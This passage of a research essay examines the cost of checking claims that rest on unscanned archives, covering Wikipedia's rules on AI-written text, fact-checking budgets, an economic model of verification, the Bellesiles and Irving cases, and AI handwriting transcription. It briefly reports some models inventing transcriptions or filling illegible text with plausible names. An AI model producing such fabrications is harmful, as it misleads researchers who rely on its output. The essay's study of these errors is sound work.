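Pangram probably raised few false alarms. A team including researchers from Princeton and the University of Mississippi later ran it on student edits from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT, and it classed all of them as human. Missed cases are a bigger worry. Wiki Education says in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update published six months later, that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

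The problem extends beyond students. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two other detectors on newly created articles. They set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, and the detectors flagged over 5% of the new English articles. They didn't check the footnotes, so their work can't fill the gap in Wiki Education's study.

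### Banning the text, or choosing what to check

In *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post on repeating the experiment with the fibs, Magnus recalls the computer scientist Jim Hendler remarking that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its community changed its practices to deal with some of the early worries, and that ChatGPT has no such community. Wikipedia's editors have since had to change their practices again because of chatbots.

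On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing and, under separate rules, to translate articles. The German Wikipedia had already chosen a broader ban, supported by almost two-thirds of voters, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

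Part of the case for a ban is that it saves volunteers work. Wikipedia's page on large language models says contributors should not add to the maintenance burden on other volunteers. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can work 24 hours a day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person. Under the ban, an editor who can show that a chatbot wrote a passage can remove it without opening any of the sources, so removing a passage that cites an unscanned letter takes no more work than removing one that cites a website.

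A ban on chatbot text also removes true statements, and an encyclopedia can accept that loss more easily than a historian with one question about Pell. Nor does a ban help someone who has chosen to ask a chatbot about the customs service. It is also hard to enforce. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people naturally write like a chatbot, so editors need more evidence than style.

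Wiki Education therefore uses Pangram to decide which text needs a closer look, and doesn't treat a flag as proof that AI wrote it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which Lebleu co-founded, work in a similar way. They look for suspicious phrasing, compare the text with its sources and check the same editor's other recent additions. A high detector score isn't enough to justify fast deletion. One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for mismatches between claims and sources, but Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

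AI-written articles with bad citations can look respectable. A passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French works that exist, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a different creature. Few readers of an English article on a beetle would have checked either source.

Wiki Education's results from this approach are encouraging. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of its autumn 2025 participants to add AI text to live articles, but Pangram flagged only 5%. Participants may have added less AI text, learned to disguise it, or both, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

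Detecting AI-written text doesn't depend on where the cited source is kept, so it can also flag suspicious claims about paper records. Somebody must still pay for each visit to the archive to check them. Detection doesn't help in choosing between a chatbot's own answers, since AI wrote all of them.

### Four warnings for translators

The rules for translators came from a dispute over paid work. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. One of its job ads offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. A full-time translator would earn about $5 to $18 an article, roughly what Kew charges to check and copy one page.

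Lebleu spot-checked some of the first translations on a list and found swapped sources and added sentences with no source. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a book and page number for the family's origins, but the page didn't mention the family. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepted that errors occur but said that translators earn an hourly rate and have no fixed quota. He said that in some of the bad cases, translators had produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked, which in hindsight was a warning sign. OKA now has a second model compare each draft with the original, in addition to human review.

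Wikipedia's editors chose not to ban OKA's translators outright. Instead, a translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for content that fails verification is blocked at the next example. Editors may then delete the translator's other work without checking it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Five proven failures can therefore lead editors to delete hundreds of footnotes they haven't checked.

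The rule works best when checks take little time and money and errors are common. If two-thirds of a translator's footnotes fail, an editor choosing at random needs seven or eight checks on average to find five failures. If one in ten fails, the editor needs about 50. With sources online, eight checks might take an afternoon and 50 might take a week. If each check required a two-hour search at Kew, at £311.60 per search, eight would cost about £2,500 and 50 about £15,600.

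Paper records can also make it harder to prove that a citation is wrong. Lebleu could open the book at the cited page and see that the family wasn't there. But a vague reference to "the port's outgoing correspondence" doesn't tell an editor which page to check, so a careless contributor could avoid warnings by being less precise. The rule also assumes that the contributor has an account to lose.

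### Opening the cited page

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, has tried to make citations easier to check. It scans books that Wikipedia cites and turns page numbers in footnotes into links to the scanned pages. By late 2019 it had linked about 130,000 references to some 50,000 books. A reader could preview the cited page and, for many books, borrow the whole scan for a limited time.

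In 2020, four large publishers sued the Internet Archive over its book lending. A federal court in New York ruled for them in March 2023, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* in September 2024. The Internet Archive withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending, but believed it could still show short passages, such as the page behind a Wikipedia footnote. Someone checking a single sentence may therefore have lost little, but may have to find the book elsewhere if they need the whole chapter to understand it.

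The same method would work for box 212, but only the archive could supply the letters for scanning, whereas many libraries can supply a published book. The Internet Archive also uses Wikipedia's footnotes to help choose which books to scan. A chatbot's references would be a poor guide to which boxes to scan, because some of them cite boxes that don't exist.

### Asking for the passage

When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it summarises. If the contributor can do that, the text can return. Many instructors who tried to verify their students' work this way came to the same conclusion as the staff, even when the students had sworn they wrote it themselves. Wiki Education is now adding an exercise in which new participants try to verify text that Pangram flagged in an earlier participant's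 article.

Quoting the supporting passage goes further than Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which requires only a footnote. It takes an honest contributor little effort, because anyone who has just summarised a paragraph can find it again. A contributor who pasted in a chatbot's answer has to do the research or give up the claim. With the quotation, the checker no longer has to search the whole source.

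Of these responses, this one applies best to an unscanned record. A historian who has read the letter about Pell probably has notes or a photograph and could send the relevant lines in a few minutes. Someone who knows the letter only from a chatbot would have to visit Kew or pay for a search.

A quotation from a paper document is weaker evidence than one from a website, because the checker can't search for the words online. A chatbot could easily invent two sentences in the style of an 1840s customs officer. A photograph of the page with its reference visible is better evidence, although image generators can fake that too. An exact document reference and date from the contributor make the claim much cheaper to check, even without a photograph. The copying staff at Kew could go straight to the letter for £11.44, whereas a two-hour search with ten copies would cost £336.72.

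## What do fact-checkers and historians spend on checking, and what do they leave out?

Checking a claim costs far less when the evidence is already online. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report what they paid for checks of this kind while building JSFactCheckBench, a test of how well language models check facts. They collected two chatbot answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A small language model split the 170 answers into 1,952 separate claims, and three professional annotators independently judged every one.

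The annotators spent 294 person-hours on the work, at a cost of $14,632. Each judgement took about three minutes. Three annotators judged each claim, so a claim took about nine minutes of labour and cost about $7.50. The average answer contained between 11 and 12 claims, so checking a whole answer took about an hour and 45 minutes and cost about $86.

The price is this low partly because the annotators only had to read. Software had searched the web and picked up to ten pages per claim from a list of trusted sites, such as those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. The annotators read the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. The $7.50 covers the annotation contract, not the time the researchers spent drawing up the list and writing the instructions.

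### What a nine-minute check can't settle

The researchers removed duplicates and garbled claims, which left 1,913.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Not a checkable statement | 175 | 9.1% |

If we count only the claims that got a definite verdict, the price rises to about $12.40 each.

The search found at least one page for all but two of the 1,913 claims, and more than nine on average, so at most two of the 559 unsettled claims came with no pages. One annotator with good evidence was normally enough to move a claim out of the "not enough information" category. One example of that category in the annotators' guidelines is the exact minute when the baseball player Ohtani was born, which a hospital or his family may well have on paper.

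Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. They also told annotators not to use pages that required a login or payment, and not to follow links to further pages. Official reports and scholarly articles are often PDFs, so these rules probably excluded some of the best evidence. The excluded pages might have settled some of the other claims, but the researchers didn't test how many of the 559 claims a larger budget would have settled.

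The budget therefore affected which true claims were labeled as true in the dataset. A correct claim whose proof is on page 40 of a PDF gets the same label as a made-up claim that nobody can trace. Anyone who then uses only the supported and refuted claims will have a sample of claims that were easy to settle.

The rule for negative claims would cause more trouble with paper records. If a claim said that something had not happened, and none of the pages mentioned it happening, the annotators marked the claim as supported. This is sensible for the example in the guidelines, that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024, because the agency would have put such an announcement online. But under the same rule, annotators would mark "The Collector dismissed Thomas Pell" as "not enough information" and "The Collector never dismissed Thomas Pell" as supported,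 although they would know equally little about both.

### What a professional fact-check costs

Professional fact-checkers also have to find the claim, trace where it came from and write an article about it. Recent figures for the time and money this takes are hard to find. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, covers budgets and staffing but doesn't give the hours or cost per check.

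The best clue to what fact-checkers spend dates from 2019, when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made $171,800 in six months from its work for Facebook. Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, also reports this figure. Full Fact counted 96 published checks in that time, so Facebook paid about $1,790 per check, more than 200 times what Niwa and colleagues paid per claim. The checks may have cost Full Fact more or less than Facebook paid.

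A two-hour search at Kew with ten copies now costs £337, which would add about a quarter to the $1,790 cost of such a check (roughly £1,400 at 2019 exchange rates). A newsroom could sometimes afford that for an important story. The ten-week wait may be the bigger obstacle, because few rumours on social media are still news by then.

Fact-checkers have to be selective. They start by looking for "check-worthy" claims, according to *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), which is based on interviews with them. In 2025, nearly nine in ten of the organisations in the network's survey checked claims about social issues, and almost as many checked claims about elections and public health. The share that checked any historical claims fell from 59.9% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025. The shares fell for every topic, and the network says it is unclear whether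 organisations lacked resources or deliberately narrowed their scope. The survey asked only whether an organisation had covered a topic at all, so the number of historical checks may have fallen by more or less than the share did.

The network's code of principles also discourages checks that rely on paper records, though probably not intentionally. It requires members to document their sources in enough detail for others to replicate the findings. A fact-checker who had read the letter about Pell could publish a photograph of it, but a reader who wanted to see the rest of box 212 would have to go to Kew or pay for a search.

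### Who pays

Much of the money for fact-checking has come from technology companies, and they are cutting back. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects in this programme in early 2025, about a third of active fact-checking projects worldwide. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States.

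Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The survey's averages for all sources of revenue add up to about 128%, so these shares are only a rough guide. But other answers also suggest that funding declined, with 45.3% of organisations reporting a fall in revenue and 38.3% cutting full-time staff.

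Google has withdrawn money too. In 2024 it provided more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income, either directly or through funds it supports (Tobitt, 2026, *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*). In October 2025, Full Fact announced that all of this funding had ended or would not be renewed (Full Fact, 2025). Google also decided to end its ClaimReview programme, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). ClaimReview was a set of tags that helped search engines find fact-checks and show them to users. Without it, fewer people may see fact-checks that have already been paid for.

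Most fact-checking projects have survived so far. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counts 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 closed during 2025 and ten opened. But 56.9% of organisations in the network's survey got at least half their revenue from a single source. In Vera Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, Glenn Kessler, the former editor of the Washington Post's Fact Checker, warned against relying on "the whims of one entity".

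Meta still funds many fact-checking organisations. It renewed many of its contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. In September 2026 Meta said it would extend Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, to 16 Latin American countries. It also suggested that its work with professional fact-checkers could end, according to Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

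Volunteers and professional fact-checkers check different things. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. He found community notes on 3% of them, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that the bureau had checked. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. Both sides could be right, because volunteers can produce more corrections than professionals while leaving out most of the claims professionals would have chosen.

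### Why too few people pay for checks

Suppose 50 people would each pay £10 to know whether the Collector dismissed Pell. Together they value the answer at £500, and a search at Kew would cost about £337, so the search is worth commissioning. But nobody will pay £337 for something worth £10 to them, and each would do better to wait for someone else to pay and then read the result for free. Economists call something like this a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

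In the network's survey, 96.4% of organisations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall. Charging readers could recover some of the costs, but it would keep out many of the people who had seen the false claim. So fact-checkers depend on funders who are willing to pay for work that mostly benefits other people.

The company that produced the claim has little reason to pay either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) relates a company's spending on checks to how much of the harm from its AI's errors the company bears. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In its equations, a company that bears a tenth of the harm stops checking once another £1 spent on checks would prevent less than £10 of harm. Society would be better off if the company continued until another £1 prevented only £1 of harm. A chatbot's developer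 probably bears very little of the harm from a false claim about a customs clerk, since that harm falls on the historian who repeats it and the archivist who has to look for the letter.

### The model with two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy around the difference between the cost of doing a task with AI and the cost of checking the result. In simplified notation, the cost of automating a task is

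cost to automate = H ÷ (K × (A + P)),

where H is the complexity of the task, K is the amount of computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private knowledge that companies hold. The cost of verifying the result is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the truth to come out, and S is the expert's experience.

Companies automate a task when that costs less than a human worker, but people can afford to check the result only if checking costs less than some budget. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automation and leaves the cost of checking unchanged. Checkers need years to build up experience, and the wages of the best experts may rise faster than their speed. AI may also take over the junior work that used to train experts. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply to grow faster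 than the share that people can afford to check. They call this difference the Measurability Gap, and expect companies to use AI without checking its work where somebody else will suffer from the mistakes.

The results are theoretical. They follow from equations that the three economists chose partly for convenience, and the two curves aren't estimated from data. The economists sketch several extensions, including the one about AI systems checking each other, and leave the full treatment to a later version. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary from the business school where Catalini works, calls the study a working paper.

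The size of the gap can also be misleading. If AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero, yet nobody can afford to check anything the AI does. The model's separate measure, the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, is more useful for archival claims.

The claim about Pell fits the general picture better than it fits the formula for verification. Catalini and colleagues assume that an experienced expert can often judge how something will turn out without waiting for the result. A historian of the customs service could say whether Pell's dismissal is plausible, and would find the letter faster than a beginner, but could not know from experience what is in an unread box. The formula also multiplies the expert's wage by the whole waiting time, because the expert remains responsible until the result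 is known. That may be reasonable for a venture capitalist with money at stake for years, but someone waiting ten weeks for a copy from Kew can do other work. The formula also has no separate term for access to the evidence, although putting the letters online would cut the cost of checking without making anyone more experienced.

### AI can make checking cheaper too

One objection to the model is that checkers can use AI too. In the network's survey, 53.3% of organisations said they had integrated AI tools into their work. Overall, 77.4% used AI for research or gathering information and 55.5% for translation. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes fact-checkers turning to AI to work faster and at a larger scale as their funding shrinks and the tools improve.

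Catalini and colleagues allow for this in an extension they sketch, where the cost to verify is the lower of the human's cost and the AI's, which falls as computing power grows. They worry that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so that checking looks cheap and thorough while both make the same mistakes.

Niwa and colleagues provide some evidence on how much AI can help. They asked six models to label 1,738 of their claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table shows scores for the two commercial models, both since superseded. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.31.

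| What the model had to go on | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage the annotators had relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Both models did much better when given evidence than from memory, and lost only some of that gain when they had to find the relevant extract themselves. This supports the objection for claims whose evidence is online. AI could do a cheap first pass through the pages and leave doubtful cases to people.

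The four smaller models were easier to mislead. When one of them was given the relevant passage and the claim, it labelled 54% of claims as supported, close to the true figure of 53%. When it was also given the question and the chatbot's whole answer, it labelled 93% as supported, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. The surrounding text seems to have made the claims look more credible.

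None of this helps with a letter that nobody has scanned. If AI makes online claims much cheaper to check but helps less with claims that depend on paper records, the difference in cost will grow, and people with a limited budget will have even more reason to choose the online ones.

### Counting guns in probate records

Historians seldom repeat each other's archival research because, as in other fields, the work is expensive and mainly benefits other people. Two well-known exceptions happened because someone had an unusually strong motive to check.

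Michael Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued in a 1996 article and then in *Arming America* (2000) that guns had been much less common in early America than people assumed. Some of the most striking evidence came from probate inventories, the lists of dead people's possessions that courts kept. Bellesiles reported going through more than 11,000 of them and finding guns in only about 15% of those from 1765 to 1790. In 2001 the book won the Bancroft Prize, one of the highest awards for books on American history.

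The argument bore on the American dispute over gun control, so the book attracted readers who wanted to test it. Clayton Cramer, a software engineer who also wrote about the history of gun laws, had doubted the 1996 article because the period sources Cramer was reading kept mentioning guns. James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, and Justin Heather examined the probate evidence. They couldn't recalculate the percentages in the book's main table because it omitted the number of inventories from each county. Bellesiles said that a flood at Emory had ruined the original notes.

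There seems to be no public count of the hours the critics spent. Rereading all 11,000 inventories at 15 minutes each would have taken 2,750 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, plus travel to courthouses and archives across the country. Lindgren and Heather instead looked for places where the evidence was easier to get. They used the published early records of Providence, Rhode Island, to find that Bellesiles had counted guns in about a hundred wills there that didn't exist. They also used data that other historians had collected. In a national sample from 1774, guns appeared in 54% of the detailed inventories of men's estates. Across eight sets of records, the figure for men ranged from 50% to 73%.

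Another check took little more than asking whether the records existed. Bellesiles had cited probate records from San Francisco for the 1850s, but local officials said the earthquake and fire of 1906 had destroyed them. He later said the records had been in a different archive across the bay, but its staff disputed this.

Emory eventually appointed three outside historians to investigate. In their report, which the university published in October 2002, they found evidence of falsification in the main table and said that Bellesiles's scholarly integrity was seriously in question, but they did not conclude that he had invented the probate research. Bellesiles disputed the findings and resigned. Columbia University withdrew the Bancroft Prize that December, six years after the original article and about two years after the book.

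### David Irving's footnotes

In the second case, David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and Penguin Books for libel in 1996 because Lipstadt's *Denying the Holocaust* had described him as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. English law required the defendants to prove that what they had published was substantially true, so Penguin had a strong reason to pay for a thorough check of Irving's sources. Nobody had done one in more than 30 years of his career.

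The defence hired Richard Evans, a historian of Germany at Cambridge, who spent about two years on the work with two research students. That is at most about six person-years, and probably less. Their report ran to more than 700 pages and still covered only part of what Irving had written. They concentrated on subjects where Irving made strong claims about the evidence, including a series of documents that supposedly showed Hitler protecting the Jews, and the death toll from the bombing of Dresden. They traced Irving's statements back to the German documents and read those in full. Court rules also gave the defence access to Irving's diaries and letters, which an ordinary reviewer couldn't have demanded.

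Two entries in the telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, show why someone had to read the originals. On 30 November 1941 Himmler noted a transport of Jews from Berlin and the words "keine Liquidierung" ("no liquidation"). Irving presented this as evidence that Hitler had issued a general order against killing Jews, but the note was about one trainload. In the next day's entry, Irving misread the handwritten word "haben" (have) as "Juden" (Jews), which turned a note that SS administrators had to stay into an instruction that Jews were to stay where they were. Both claims were wrong, even though the log was real and the dates were right.

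Historians had known about part of this for decades. The German historian Martin Broszat criticised Irving's use of the first entry in 1977, the year *Hitler's War* came out in English. Corrections of single passages did some damage to Irving's reputation, but they couldn't show whether the errors were ordinary carelessness. Evans's report could, because the many errors it found across different books consistently favoured Hitler, while careless mistakes should have gone in both directions.

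The judge, Charles Gray, ruled for Lipstadt and Penguin in April 2000, finding that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented historical evidence for ideological reasons. The defence cost roughly £2 million, but only part of that paid for checking footnotes, because the total included the lawyers and several other expert witnesses. The court ordered Irving to pay the defendants' costs, but he went bankrupt in 2002 and the defence bore most of the bill.

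## Can volunteers and machines bring the evidence within reach?

Richard Evans's team needed the original page of Himmler's telephone log to show that Irving had read "haben" as "Juden". If an archive had put that page online with a reliable transcription, any reader could have checked the word in a minute. Putting a paper record online in this form takes five stages, and volunteers and AI reduce the cost of some stages much more than others.

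| Stage | What volunteers can do | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the record | Ask for it | Very little |
| Describing it | Add names, dates and subjects, given an image | Draft a description of each document, given an image |
| Scanning it | Some of the work, in the building and under supervision | Nothing that involves handling paper |
| Transcribing it | All of it, slowly | Produce a draft for about a cent a page |
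| Reviewing the transcription | Much of it, if they are willing | Point out words that two programs read differently |

Most entries in the last column require a scanned image. If nobody has scanned box 212, better handwriting recognition won't help anyone find out whether it holds a letter about Thomas Pell.

### Two ways to organise volunteers

In one design, several volunteers transcribe the same page independently, and software merges their versions based on where they agree. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription* (Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues) describes this as the usual method on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps with research. In the other, volunteers work on one shared transcription, and someone else reviews it. The Library of Congress uses this method in its By the People programme. Volunteers do both the transcribing and the reviewing,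 and the finished text goes back to the Library's website (Algee (2025), *Putting the American Revolution in Context Through Transcription*).

*Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* (Brumfield, 2012) notes that projects mainly use a single shared transcription for long prose. Software can easily compare five versions of a surname, but five versions of a long letter are harder to compare because they may differ in line breaks, crossings-out and marginal notes.

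The case for independent readers rests on some simple arithmetic. Suppose each of three readers gets a word wrong 5% of the time, and one reader's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

This is an upper limit, because the two wrong readers must also make the same mistake. If one writes "Bell" and another "Pull", there is no majority and the software can send the word to an expert. With five readers the limit drops to about 0.12%.

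That accuracy takes a lot of labour. By one estimate, a researcher needs 45 minutes to transcribe a page of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's manuscripts but under two and a half minutes to check someone else's transcription. At that speed, three independent transcriptions would take two and a quarter hours, while one transcription plus a check would take about 47 minutes. But a reviewer who has just read "Thomas Bell" on the screen may see a B in the manuscript because of it, so the 0.73% doesn't apply to a shared transcription.

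### What volunteers have produced

Those times come from Transcribe Bentham, a project at University College London that started in 2010. Causer, Grint and colleagues (2018) point out in *‘Making such bargain’* that few projects have measured both accuracy and cost. They analysed 4,364 transcripts that volunteers submitted over about 20 months. Staff compared each one with the manuscript and timed the check.

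The volunteers transcribed about 1.18 million words, and staff altered roughly 1% of them. Staff approved 46% of the transcripts without changing the text and made ten or more changes to 8%. In one check, which took three and a quarter minutes, they changed "respects" to "reports" and "Brumbury" to "Bunbury". The true error rate may be somewhat above 1%, because staff worked from the volunteer's version and could have accepted a plausible misreading. Causer and colleagues describe checking as partly a matter of impression.

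By the end of the study, a check cost about £0.97 of a senior researcher's time, compared with £18.35 for the same researcher to transcribe the page. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up and running the project. Two funders had put in £589,000, including about £192,000 for scanning. Excluding scanning, that is roughly £36 for each of the 10,986 pages volunteers had worked on by September 2014, about twice the cost of paying a researcher to transcribe a page.

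Causer and colleagues expected the savings to come later. They estimated that checking the remaining 61,110 pages would cost about £59,000, whereas transcribing them would cost £1.12 million. After the whole £589,000 is subtracted, the estimated saving is still nearly £500,000, excluding the costs of future management and hosting.

The volunteers' pace depended heavily on the material. They worked on an average of 34 pages a week in the first part of the study. The rate rose to 129 a week after the project added the British Library's Bentham papers, which are mostly family letters and other correspondence. Letters tend to be shorter, easier to read and more fun than drafts on philosophy. At the 2014 rate, volunteers would have finished the whole collection by 2025. But they had reached only 19,287 pages by November 2017, an average of about 51 a week since September 2014. At that pace, the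 work would last until about 2037.

By the People is much larger. The Library of Congress offered volunteers nearly a million pages in the programme's first five years (Library of Congress, 2023) and announced over a million completed transcriptions after seven (Library of Congress, 2026), or about 2,700 a week. On Zooniverse, volunteers have finished 3,416 of 3,417 items in a project on the Colored Conventions, the political meetings that Black Americans held in the nineteenth century. The project began in February 2026 and retires an item after five readings, according to Zooniverse's *Transcribe 2026 Statistics* (2026), so each task took about 17,000 readings. Another project retires an item after 30 (Zooniverse's *USC Transcribes Together Statistics*, 2026). None of these figures measures how accurate the text is.

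Even a million transcriptions is small compared with the number of pages archives scan. NARA, the US national archive, put 129 million pages online in fiscal 2025. Volunteers working at the average rate of By the People would need about 900 years to transcribe them.

### How well machines read handwriting

A model can work through that many pages. Generative History's blog post *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, written by a historian, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including letters, minutes and legal papers. The model got 1.67% of characters and 4.42% of words wrong, at about one cent a page. Most errors involved punctuation, capitals or ambiguous text. Without those, 1.33% of words were wrong, close to the share that staff altered in Transcribe Bentham. The two figures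 come from different documents and different kinds of check, so they don't show that the model is as accurate as the volunteers.

Names and numbers, which are often the words a checker needs, made up 6% of the model's errors. On pages the length of Bentham's, that works out to very roughly seven wrong names or numbers in every ten pages.

The results are much worse for many other languages and scripts. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages. The table shows the percentage of characters that three general-purpose models got wrong on some of the handwritten documents.

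| Documents | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mixed papers | 4.3 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| Chinese, modern handwriting | 5.0 | 13.8 | 41.8 |
| French, personal writings, 1914–18 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 25.8 |
| Latin, medieval books of hours | 7.4 | 11.7 | 52.6 |
| Norwegian, letters and diaries, 19th–20th century | 8.3 | 10.2 | 24.9 |
| French, parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 36.9 |
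| Dutch, ships' journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| German, administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 |
| All handwriting in the test | 28.5 | 31.2 | 59.5 |

Most rows are based on about ten images, so a single bad page can change a figure a lot. The test also scores whole pages, so a model that reads every word correctly but takes the columns in the wrong order scores poorly. Even so, a draft with half its characters wrong is little use to someone checking a German court file.

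Medieval manuscripts are hard too. *ATHAAR* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, got 16.3% to 21.7% of characters wrong in Arabic scientific works. The share of wrong words was about three to four times as high, because one misread dot can change a whole Arabic word. In December 2025 tests on English legal rolls, reported in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably, returned nothing for two and gave the wrong number of lines for nine. Grok 4.1 made up a transcription, which is much worse for someone checking a claim than Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to try.

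Training a model specially for old documents can help. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on historical pages in dozens of languages. On handwriting, the model's output was 70.1% similar to the correct text, compared with 63.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, and it cost far less to run. But the small model had no such advantage on the Arabic manuscripts in *ATHAAR*, where it got at least 59% of characters wrong.

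Newer models have replaced most of these, and progress has been quick. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't produce a reasonable transcription of the English legal rolls, but its successor sometimes got only 20% of the words wrong. The rates above are therefore probably too pessimistic for late 2026, especially for the languages where models started furthest behind.

### Errors that read well

Older transcription software tends to make errors that are easy to spot. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes building a digital assistant from the papers of John Henry McCray, a civil rights activist and newspaper editor. A conventional program had transcribed 19,504 of the documents in 2018. Many were handwritten and came out as near-gibberish. A person skimming them would have noticed, and the team could filter out transcripts with too little recognisable language.

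Language models are trained to make each piece of text a likely continuation of what came before. This helps with a smudged word, since the rest of the sentence often shows what it must be, but it also means the errors tend to be real words in sensible sentences. In the test of Gemini 3 Pro, 61% of errors replaced what was on the page with something statistically more likely. A reader who sees "Tkomos Pcll" knows to check the image, but if the model turns "Thomas Pell" into "Thomas Bell", the reader has no reason to suspect an error, and a search for "Pell" will miss the record.

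Such a mistake barely changes the usual accuracy scores. Changing the P to a B in a letter of 1,500 characters adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the character error rate (CER). *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse errors in transcripts of mostly typewritten papers from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973–85. The best model on the study's main measure got only 1.72% of characters wrong on a typical page. Yet models replaced people's names with other names, swapped one country for another and added people to lists. Most of the substitutions occurred where the image was clearly legible. The models had instructions to mark unreadable text as illegible, but most filled one blank patch with plausible words.

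Generative History found no invented text in its tests. The difference may come from the documents or from the models. The Uruguayan scans were poor copies from microfilm, and Gardella and colleagues used only models they could run on their own machines, for privacy. But the leading commercial models can also invent text. HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up historically plausible passages when they could no longer follow the text of Chinese newspapers from the 1940s.

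Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, tested whether models correct what they are supposed to copy. They used real pen strokes to build images of false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, and asked models to transcribe them. An accurate transcription would keep the 5. A model that writes 333 has either misread the digit or corrected the arithmetic, so the researchers worked out how many such changes each model's ordinary misreadings would produce.

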